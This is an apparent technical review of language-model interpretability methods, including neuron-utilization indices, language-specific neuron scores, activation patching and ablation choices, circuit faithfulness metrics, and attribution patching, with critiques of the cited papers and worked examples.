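| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| BIG-bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 27.4 | 17.6 | 17.7 |

The percentage of neurons counted depends partly on the number of questions, so values of 1% for coding and 18% for general knowledge don't show how much of a model each one uses. MMLU has 86 times as many questions as HumanEval. Subject matter also has an effect, since the science questions give higher values than a set of mathematics problems four times as large. The 164 HumanEval responses could have included up to 16.4% of the neurons, so values around 1% mean that the same neurons repeatedly ranked highest.

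Cao and colleagues mostly use the index to compare different models on the same questions, which avoids the problem of sample size. But a low value still has more than one explanation. The model may have general mechanisms that serve many questions, or it may have a few neurons that strongly affect common tokens whatever the question is.

### The Utility Law

Cao and colleagues computed the index for models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then fitted a curve to the general-purpose models, leaving out those specialised for code or mathematics. With six of the seven benchmarks pooled (MMLU was too expensive to run on every model), they obtained

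MUI = −3.534 ln(P) + 26.049

where P is accuracy in percent. They call this inverse relationship the Utility Law. According to the formula, doubling a model's accuracy lowers its MUI by about 2.4 percentage points. At 100% accuracy the MUI would be 9.77%, which they suggest may be a limit on how small a share of its neurons a model can manage with, though they warn that the figure may be imprecise. In the paper's first version, *Revisiting LLM Evaluation through Mechanism Interpretability* (2025), the constants were −4.632 and 28.305, and the limit was 6.97%. I.e. the "limit" moved by almost three points between versions of the same paper, and it would move again with a different cutoff or a different number of questions.

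Larger models do not fit the law well. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has about the same accuracy on GSM8K as the 7B version (84.7% and 84.5%), but its MUI is 5.3% compared with 2.3%. On MMLU, the 14B model is clearly more accurate (77.2% compared with 71.3%), but its MUI is also higher (31.1% compared with 17.7%). Under the law, its higher MUI should mean that it is the weaker model. Cao and colleagues describe the results for larger models as "basically consistent" with their claims, which is hard to reconcile with this pair.

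They derive four corollaries from the law. One is that a rise in MUI during training may be a sign of declining abilities outside the test set. The coding version of Qwen2.5-7B fits this. Its MUI is higher than the general version's on both HumanEval and GSM8K, while its accuracy is higher on HumanEval and lower on GSM8K. They also name the four combinations of changes in accuracy and MUI: "evolving" when accuracy rises and MUI falls, "accumulating" when both rise, "coarsening" when accuracy falls and MUI rises, and "collapsing" when both fall.

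Their evidence from OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training, is less clear. MUI mostly rises early in training, and on all seven benchmarks it is lower after 4 trillion tokens than after 3 trillion. But most of the improvement in accuracy came between 3.5 and 4 trillion tokens. During that period, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 16.8% to 68.2%, while MUI fell only from 5.4% to 5.1%. Accuracy improved on all seven benchmarks, but MUI rose on three, fell on two and stayed the same on two.

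As another corollary, Cao and colleagues predicted that MUI would rise on benchmarks whose test questions had leaked into the training data (contamination). They trained three models on test questions, and MUI rose in 10 of 12 cases. The exceptions were both Llama models on MBPP, where accuracy rose by 25 and 11 points while MUI fell slightly, which counts as "evolving" under the scheme above.

According to the corollary on comparing models, the better of two models should have higher accuracy and lower MUI. To test this, Cao and colleagues divided accuracy by the square root of MUI and ranked nine models by the result. This ranking agreed with a reference ranking slightly better than a ranking by accuracy alone did, with an average rank correlation of 0.894 compared with 0.864. However, they had made the reference ranking by hand, guided by their own plot of MUI against accuracy, so the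 comparison is circular.

The remaining corollary, that more diverse data gives a higher MUI, has the best support. It also nearly follows from the definition.

### Other scores and cutoffs

Cao and colleagues checked whether their results depend on how they select neurons. They ablated the selected neurons and found that accuracy fell much faster than when they ablated random ones. They also recomputed the index with raw activations and with a gradient-based score, and the new values had an average rank correlation of 0.921 with the originals. If they computed this correlation across benchmarks as well as models, a high value is almost guaranteed, because HumanEval gives the lowest index values and MMLU the highest under every selection rule.

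The choice of score affects which model appears to use a smaller share of its units. With direct logit contributions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a lower MUI on GSM8K than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2.3% versus 3.5%). With raw activations, the Qwen model has the higher MUI on GSM8K (2.0% versus 1.7%), and its MUI on MMLU is more than twice the Llama model's. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the law has more outliers when they change the method.

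For the feature-based version, Cao and colleagues used SAEs with about 128,000 features per layer and selected the top 50. Llama-3.1-8B then had an MUI of 13.0% on MMLU, and Gemma-2-9B had 9.6%. Selecting the top 10 instead gave 5.6% and 4.8%. Llama's MUI is higher in both cases, but the percentages depend on the cutoff, so neither pair measures the share of features that MMLU needs. Few models have public SAEs for every layer, and they say that this rules out a fair comparison between models.

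### Counting experts and neurons

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model such as DeepSeek-V3, the MLP sub-networks are called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Some designs add shared experts, which process every token. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the MUI to such models. It multiplies each neuron's score by the weight the router gives that neuron's expert, and again selects the top 0.1% in each layer for each response. The denominator includes the neurons of all experts, even those the router never chose.

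Experts are counted separately. An expert is "key" for a task if at least one of its neurons passes the cutoff on at least 60% of the samples. Suppose that, over 100 questions, one expert has one neuron above the cutoff on 70 of them, and another has 50 neurons above it on 50 of them. Only the first expert is key. If a single sample is enough to qualify, more than 90% of experts typically count as key, and the measure can no longer distinguish between datasets.

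Ying and colleagues measured 13 models and ten checkpoints of another, OLMoE. The smaller of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models stood out because it used many experts but few neurons in each. On GSM8K, it had an MUI of 1.6% and 31% of its experts were key, while a Qwen3 model of similar accuracy had an MUI of 7.2% and 11% of its experts were key. The researchers suggest that this pattern is a sign of good generalisation.

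However, the low MUI depends on the score. When Ying and colleagues used raw activations on four benchmarks, GPT-OSS's MUI rose to 4.7% on GSM8K, and on all four benchmarks it was higher than that of two small DeepSeek models that had previously ranked above it. They nevertheless report that GPT-OSS consistently has the lowest MUI. Neurons in these models multiply two numbers computed from the input, and the main score uses only one of them. GPT-OSS again had the lowest MUI under a version of the score that used both numbers and the output weights. So a small set of neurons seems to dominate the model's direct contributions, but its activations are not unusually concentrated.

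The same caution applies to shared experts. In DeepSeek-MoE, they make up 36% of the key experts for GSM8K, and 84% of the experts that are key for all three of GSM8K, MBPP and MMLU. Ying and colleagues describe them as hubs that serve many tasks. But a shared expert processes every token, so it has far more chances to supply a high-scoring neuron than an expert that processes only the tokens routed to it.

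Their study also shows how much the percentages change with the cutoff. For the same Qwen3 model on MMLU, selecting the top 0.08%, 0.1% and 0.2% of neurons gives 23.4%, 26.1% and 36.1%, respectively. The ranking of results hardly changes. These values can't be compared with the earlier MMLU values, because Ying and colleagues used 4,000 of its questions instead of all 14,042.

Ying and colleagues interpret OLMoE's falling MUI on GSM8K as a move towards more efficient use of neurons. MUI fell from 10.5% after 1 trillion training tokens to 6.2% after 5 trillion, but accuracy never rose above 6.4%, so it is hard to see the fall as a gain in efficiency. They accept that it is still difficult to establish a direct quantitative link between MUI and generalisation.

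### Comparing activity between languages

The MUI gives the number of units that a task activates, but not whether other tasks activate the same ones. For that, a researcher has to compare tasks. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, did this for languages with a score they call language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of several languages. For every neuron, they computed p, the share of tokens in each language on which its activation was above zero. They then rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and took the entropy, which is low when a distribution is concentrated in one place:

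p′ₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₗ)

LAPE = −(p′₁ ln p′₁ + p′₂ ln p′₂ + … + p′ₗ ln p′ₗ)

Here are three made-up neurons and three languages:

| Neuron | English | French | Japanese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2% | 60% | 2% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.28 |

Neuron 1 is the most active of the three and has the highest possible entropy, so the method rejects it. This is an advantage over a plain count, which would rank it first. Neurons 2 and 3 have the same score, because rescaling removes the difference between firing on 60% of French tokens and firing on 3%. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a neuron to fire often in at least one language. They set this threshold at the 95th percentile of all the activation probabilities (0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B), which excludes neuron 3 but not neuron 2.

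The score depends on which languages are in the comparison. If a researcher adds Spanish, and neuron 2 also fires on 60% of Spanish tokens, its LAPE rises from 0.28 to 0.84 even though the network hasn't changed. Tang and colleagues list this as a limitation. The "Donkey Kong transistors" label similarly depended on which games were compared. A low score also doesn't always identify a single language, since *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that neurons shared by several languages still count as specific to those languages if their LAPE is low enough.

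Finally, Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. LLaMA-2 70B has 2.29 million neurons, so this cutoff determines the total of roughly 23,000 "language-specific" neurons. Their distribution across languages is more informative. Only 836 belong to English, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the six other languages. Tang and colleagues suspect that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it dominates the training data. But a neuron that fires for English and every other language has high entropy and is not counted, so the low number does not show that the model uses few neurons for English.

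LAPE measures how often a neuron fires but not how strongly, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10. In LLaMA models, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers, and Tang and colleagues check only whether one of them is positive. If the other is close to zero, an "active" neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream. They also tried using mean activation values instead of frequencies, but the damage from zeroing the neurons this selected spread more to other languages.

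Later studies have applied the method to other units and other kinds of language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses it on both neurons and SAE features. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies it to programming languages and warns that the result is "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds".

Findings about where language-specific neurons are located have not carried over to newer models. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 of these neurons in the second layer, about 100 in each layer from the 5th to the 47th, and over 1,000 in each of the last four. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, ran LAPE on four newer models and 21 languages, and found few in the early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, most were in layers 17 to 28. They present this as a difference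 between the models, and it may well be, but they also used more languages and a different text collection, and either could change which neurons fall into the lowest 1%.

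## Replacing a component and measuring the change

None of these counts can show whether a model's answer depends on a neuron, so researchers also replace the value of the neuron, or of any other component, and measure how the output changes. They have to choose the prompts, the measure of the output and the replacement value, and different choices can give very different results for the same component.

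### An intervention step by step

Much of this research uses a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

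The second recurring task is subject-verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" after "The parents", as in the earlier example, and "is" after "The parent".

To find out whether a particular head matters for IOI, a researcher can do the following:

1. Collect prompts on which the model does the task well.
2. Pair each prompt with a counterfactual input, a slightly changed version that usually has a different answer. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" should end in "John".
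3. Choose an output measure, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
4. Run the model on both prompts, and save the head's activations and the output measure.
5. Run the model on the original prompt again, but overwrite the head's activation with the one from the counterfactual run. All later layers compute as usual from the changed residual stream.
6. Compare the output with the first run, average over many prompts, and repeat for the other heads.

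This is activation patching. It differs from ablation with a fixed value only in what replaces the activation, and many authors use "patching" and "ablation" interchangeably.

The patched head affects every later component that reads from the stream, so the result combines its direct effect on the output with its effects through other heads. Wang and colleagues separated these with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They found three heads that directly raise the logit difference by attending to "Mary" and copying the name to the output, and called them name movers. Two others, the negative name movers, reduce the logit of the name they attend to, which lowers the logit difference. The full proposed circuit has 26 heads, including some that detect the repeated name and others that stop the name movers from attending to it.

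### The counterfactual sets the question

Patching can only detect a component whose activation differs between the two prompts. Suppose a head signals that the next word should be a name. It does the same on both IOI prompts above, so exchanging its activations changes nothing, however much the model relies on it.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the Italian version of the sentence locates where the model keeps track of the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark. For IOI, they list several ways of changing the names, three of which are adapted here to the prompt about Mary and John:

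| Names in the counterfactual | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The correct name and its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The correct name, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names, and no name occurs twice |

The choice of counterfactual affects which components a study finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, first changed only the second mention of the repeated name and found only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every version of the method. Researchers who used only the first counterfactual could have reported that two of the most important heads do not matter.

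Some counterfactuals are neutral, meaning they favour no wrong answer. In the "greater-than" task, the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Researchers change the first year to one ending in 01, which makes nearly every two-digit completion valid. The three unrelated names in the table are also neutral. The swap in step 2 is not neutral because it supports "John". It therefore changes the logit difference more, so a head's effect in logits is not comparable between the two designs.

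Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that the counterfactual largely defines the task, so they fix the counterfactuals for every prompt in the datasets of *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Some other datasets already contain pairs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score responses, patches between the preferred and the rejected response to a prompt. But these responses usually differ in many ways at once, which makes it harder to tell what a component with a large effect is responding to.

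### Measuring the output

On IOI prompts, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56. It gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, but the mean probability of the correct name is only 49%, because other words could also come next. A patch can affect these three measures of the same behaviour very differently.

For example, suppose that a patch raises the logit difference by 2, and that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers. The probability of "Mary" is then 1 / (1 + e^(−logit difference)):

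| Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Does the top answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to −3 | 0.7% to 4.7% | No |
| −1 to 1 | 27% to 73% | Yes |
| 4 to 6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | No |

The same change in logits changes the probability by 46 percentage points in the middle row and by less than 2 in the last. Accuracy changes only in the middle row. A researcher measuring accuracy could conclude that one head is solely responsible for the behavior because it happened to push the model over the threshold, although several others contributed just as much. Logits suit transformers better because each component adds its output to the stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream. Taking the difference also cancels the contribution of any component that raises both names' logits equally.

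Measuring changes in probability can miss harmful components. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, patching started from a counterfactual run in which the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of their threshold of two standard deviations from the mean. The logit difference has no lower limit, and Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they used it.

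A patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model, because a counterfactual run usually favours the wrong answer strongly and the damage can make the predictions more uniform. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately. Some studies instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole set of predictions before and after the patch. It is sensitive to any change in those predictions, including changes unrelated to the task.

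### What to put in the component's place

Replacing an activation can harm a model in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the activation carried about the input, and it is the only one of the two harms that a measure of importance should capture. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with information from other components and put the network into a state that did not occur in training.

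There are five common replacement values:

- **Zero ablation** uses 0.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average over a set of inputs.
- **Resampled ablation** uses its value on another input drawn at random.
- **Counterfactual ablation** uses its value on the paired counterfactual input, as in step 5.
- **Optimal ablation**, which Li and Janson propose, uses the constant that does the least damage. They find it by gradient descent:

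a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction on input x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are.

Two tiny networks show how these can disagree. In the first, a component h is 9 or 11 with equal probability and the output is h. In the second, h is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the output is h². The counterfactual always switches h to its other value. The entries are the average squared errors in the output:

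| Replacement | Output h, with h = 9 or 11 | Output h², with h = −1 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled | 2 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 4 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, zero ablation removes both the information about which of the two values h has and the constant 10 that they share. The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B, from the first section, are a real example. In the second network, the output is always 1, so the information in h makes no difference. Zero and mean ablation still show an effect because they set h to 0, a value it never takes. Resampled and counterfactual ablation use only values that occur in practice, but these can be inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations. For example, one head's output might encode "Alice" while all the other heads are processing a sentence about Mary and John.

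Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged each head's activation over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template and token position. This keeps what is constant across those sentences, such as their grammar, and removes what varies, such as the names. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would not have removed enough, because they all repeat a name and the average would still contain the information that a name was repeated.

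Optimal ablation never does more damage on average than another method whose replacement does not depend on the input. If the replacement is drawn at random, its expected damage is the average over the constants it might draw, which cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant. Li and Janson infer that any damage beyond the optimal amount must be spoofing. On IOI, the damage from optimal ablation for the median component was 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampled ablation. If they are right, most of the damage these older methods measure is an artefact of the replacement.

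Counterfactual ablation came much closer, with a median ratio of 89%. It can do less damage than optimal ablation, because a counterfactual shares most of its words with the original and may leave useful information in place. Counterfactual and optimal ablation also ranked components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 between counterfactual and zero ablation. These results support using counterfactuals where a researcher can construct them, which is hard for broad behaviours that do not fit a template.

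A component can score low under optimal ablation even if the model needs it. If the component supplied the same necessary constant on every input, it would score zero, because the best replacement constant is the one it already supplies. Zero ablation would reveal that dependence.

Results also depend on where resampled values come from. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced a random half of the individual numbers inside the attention heads of Mistral 7B. Its accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 60% to 50% with means and 48% with zeros, but to between 18% and 27% with values from random text. Zeros did almost as well as means because most of these numbers are centred near zero. Their own method, which uses each number's most common value, gave 51%. Taking values from closely matched prompts is also called resampling,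 but it is a much milder intervention than taking them from random text.

Some studies instead corrupt the input by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words. Zhang and Nanda found signs that this disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. On normal IOI prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After the names were swapped, they behaved the same way with the names' roles exchanged. With noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers recovered only about half of the logit difference after noise, but all of it after a swap.

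### Patching in both directions

Step 5 puts a counterfactual activation into the original run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. In the opposite direction, denoising, the researcher runs the counterfactual prompt and restores the activation from the original run. Write Y(rest, head) for the logit difference when the rest of the network runs on one prompt and the head's activation comes from another:

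share lost by noising = [Y(orig, orig) − Y(orig, cf)] / [Y(orig, orig) − Y(cf, cf)]

share recovered by denoising = [Y(cf, orig) − Y(cf, cf)] / [Y(orig, orig) − Y(cf, cf)]

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, use the same two numerators under the names natural and pure indirect effect, which come from the statistics of causal mediation. Here is an invented case:

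| | Head from the original run | Head from the counterfactual run |
|---|---|---|
| Rest runs on the original prompt | 4 | 2.5 |
| Rest runs on the counterfactual prompt | 1 | −2 |

The two normal runs have logit differences of 4 and −2, a gap of 6. Noising the head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2.5, which removes 1.5/6 = 25% of the gap. Denoising it raises the difference from −2 to 1, which recovers 3/6 = 50% of the gap.

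The two shares would be equal if the head's contribution were added to everything else. Here the head contributes 1.5 when the rest of the network processes the original prompt, and 3 when it does not. Other components must partly make up for the head when they have the right information, as in the OR pairs of the first section. Backup heads, which take over when a main head fails, are one cause. A later nonlinearity already close to its maximum would have the same effect. If the head needed input from other components before it could contribute, as in an AND pair, noising would usually show the larger share.

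Neither percentage measures the head's share of the total effect, because the percentages for the head and for everything else don't add up to 100%. Noising everything except the head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, a loss of 50%. Noising the head alone loses 25%, so the two losses total 75%. In the denoising direction, the head recovers 50% and everything else recovers 75%, for a total of 125%.

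### From one component to a set

A task usually involves many components, so researchers also test the faithfulness of whole circuits. Mueller and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the average logit difference, N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone gives the same average logit difference as the full network.

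Completeness uses the opposite intervention, in which the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps the rest:

completeness = [m(N without C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here 0 is best, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report 1 minus this ratio and call it "kill", so that higher is better.

The four-unit network from the first section shows why both faithfulness and completeness are necessary. Its mean output is 1.7 normally and 0 with every unit zeroed. The circuit {B, C} gives 1.7 by itself, so its faithfulness is 100%. But when B and C are removed, C′ still works and the output is 1.2, so completeness is 71%. Adding C′ to the circuit lowers completeness to 0% without changing faithfulness.

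Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition of completeness. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit should give about the same result as removing K from the full model. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample.

Their definition of faithfulness also differs from the ratio above. Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so they report that it achieves 87% of the model's performance. This percentage leaves out the baseline m(∅), which matters whenever the baseline is not zero. Suppose a circuit has a logit difference of 1, the full model has 4, and ablating everything with counterfactual values gives −2. The circuit has 1/4 = 25% of the model's logit difference, but its faithfulness under the formula above is (1 − (−2))/(4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 50%.

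Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how far such choices change the score of the IOI circuit. They kept Wang and colleagues' definition but varied the intervention:

- Ablating connections (edges) between components gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. With edges at the specific token positions that the circuit names, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches what Wang and colleagues claim about the model.
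- Resampled values gave lower scores than means, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ignoring token positions, so that a head counts as in or out of the circuit everywhere in the sentence, lowered the scores. Some combinations of choices gave results below 0%.
- A larger set of sentences for computing the means raised the score.

A circuit can score above 100% because it leaves out components that make the correct answer less likely. Omitting the negative name movers, for example, could hide the fact that some helpful heads are missing too.

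The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 1.75/2.05 = 85%, while the average of the two ratios is (75% + 500%)/2 = 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit with the second. They also found scores of tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts, probably because the denominator was very small. Even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

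No single choice of these settings is correct. Miller and colleagues show why with a tiny transformer, whose construction is fully known, that computes at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses only the positions of its inputs, which are the same for every text of a given length. Zero ablation destroys this information, so under zero ablation the connection from the input to the head belongs in the circuit, but resampling from another text leaves the positions intact, so under resampling the connection does not belong. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods based on resampling against a list of connections based on zero ablation, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a list based on resampling, and used all three methods to score connections instead of whole components, each method recovered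 the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want an IOI circuit to include the components that make the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for those who take that behavior as given. A faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which intervention and baseline produced it. The score also depends on the circuit's size, so benchmarks now combine scores across many sizes.

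### Patching along a direction

If features correspond to directions rather than neurons, a researcher may want to patch only one direction in a layer. With a vector v of length 1, the patched activation is

patched = b + (v·a − v·b) v

where b is the layer's activation in the current run and a is its activation in the other run. This replaces the part of b that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. Researchers often search for v by gradient descent, looking for the direction whose patch changes the output in the intended way.

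Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a search can find a misleading direction of the kind mentioned in the first section. Their example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h₁ = x  h₂ = 0  h₃ = x  output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while h₂ is connected to the output but is always 0. We can patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The activations in the two runs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and the formula gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch produces this output by using the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero, and it leaves h₃ unchanged.

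This can happen in real MLP layers. They typically have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the directions among the neurons have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues searched an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that contributes very little to IOI, and found a direction that seemed to encode the position of a name. They suggest that the same mechanism explains why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in layers that do not appear to store it. They still think the method can work, and they found a direction in the residual stream for the same position information that held up in further tests against the known circuit.

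Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP directions switched the model's answer to the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model itself gets 91.6% of the prompts right. Makelov and colleagues had relied on the fall in the logit difference, which can be large without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues interpret 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, and say their own studies routinely reach much higher rates, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in Alpaca.

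Wu and colleagues also criticise the test for an illusory direction, which removes the part of v that cannot affect the output and checks whether the patch still works. In the copying network, h₃ is the right direction, but removing the ineffective part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the correct answer. However, if the remaining vector is first rescaled to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, the patch gives 5 again. They state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example rescaling removes it. The rescaled test is no better at separating the correct direction from the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because both give 5.

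Their deeper objection is that the network has more than one correct description. Rotating the axes for h₁ and h₂ by 45 degrees changes the expression for the output to x − x + x. One of the first two terms comes from the direction v, and the other always cancels it. Under this description v does carry the input to the output, and the patch works because it changes one term without changing the other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is mathematically equivalent, but they find it implausible for real models because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a cancelling pair. The nonlinearity in an MLP layer is also a reason to prefer the original axes, but it doesn't apply to this example, which is purely linear.

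## Faster estimates from gradients and learned masks

Exact patching takes at least one run of the model for each component on each prompt pair. That is easy for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. But the same model has 36,864 MLP neurons, so patching each one on 100 prompt pairs takes about 3.7 million runs, and according to *AtP* (2024), a state-of-the-art model may have billions of components to test. Testing combinations takes far more runs, because n components have 2ⁿ subsets. Ablating every subset of GPT-2 small's heads would take about 2 × 10⁴³ runs.

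Researchers usually use faster estimates to search for the components that matter, then run exact patching only on a short list. The estimates come from gradients or from training a mask over the components.

### One gradient for every component

The most common estimate is attribution patching. Let m(a) be the output measure as a function of one component's activation a, with the input fixed. The true effect of patching in the counterfactual value a′ is m(a) − m(a′). The gradient m′(a) is the rate at which m changes when a changes slightly. If m is close to a straight line between the two values, then

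m(a) − m(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · m′(a)

The right-hand side is the attribution score. For example, if a neuron's activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual, and the gradient is 0.4, its score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Patching the neuron should then lower the logit difference by about 0.6. For a head, the product is a dot product.

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, makes these estimates faster because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every activation. A researcher needs one forward pass on each prompt to record the activations and one backward pass on the original prompt, however many components there are.

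Gradient-based estimates need an output measure whose gradient is nonzero when nothing is patched. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions does not meet this requirement. It is at its minimum of 0 when nothing is patched, so its gradient is zero and so is every attribution score.

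Syed and colleagues' edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the method to the connections between components. It scores each connection by multiplying the difference in its signal by the gradient with respect to that signal, then keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores. On two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC, an automated search that prunes connections using exact patching, at recovering circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand.

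The individual estimates were poor, however. On a task about completing Python documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. Rough scores can still separate the connections that matter from the many that barely do, so they are good enough for ranking connections but not for claiming that one contributes 0.6 logits.

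### Where the straight line fails

Suppose the output is y = min(a, 1), where the activation a is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers y from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But y is flat above a = 1, so the gradient at a = 3 is 0 and the attribution score is 3 × 0 = 0. If the researcher instead starts from the counterfactual run and restores the original activation, the gradient at a = 0 is 1 and the score is 3, which is three times too large.

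This problem is called saturation. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes it in neurons that are already fully active, and warns that it produces "broken" circuits with intermediate steps missing.

Attention can saturate too. A head computes a raw score for each position, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. If a position has a weight of 0.001, raising its raw score by 6.9 brings the weight to about 0.5. The gradient at the starting point is only about 0.001, so the linear estimate of the increase is 0.007. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule that a small weight α becomes large only once the raw score has changed by about ln(1/α).

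Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the error by adding the next term of the Taylor series. With δ = a′ − a,

m(a′) − m(a) = δ · m′(a) + ½ δ² · m″(a) + remainder

For m = a², with a going from 3 to 1, the first-order term is −12 and the second-order term is +4, which add up to the true change of −8. In real models, they found that this curvature comes mainly from the network downstream of the component, and almost none of it from the component's own activation function. When they corrected the scores using only the component's own curvature, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

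Computing the full second-order term takes one additional backward pass per corrected component. Zhang and Wang therefore correct only the components with a high ratio of the second term's size to the first's. If the ratio is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate itself. For large changes, they split the path from a to a′ into several steps and correct each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

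A single second-derivative correction would not fix the estimate for min(a, 1), because the second derivative at 3 is also 0. Their method treats a score of exactly zero as unreliable, but the correction it then adds is also zero. Detecting the bend requires information from other points on the path.

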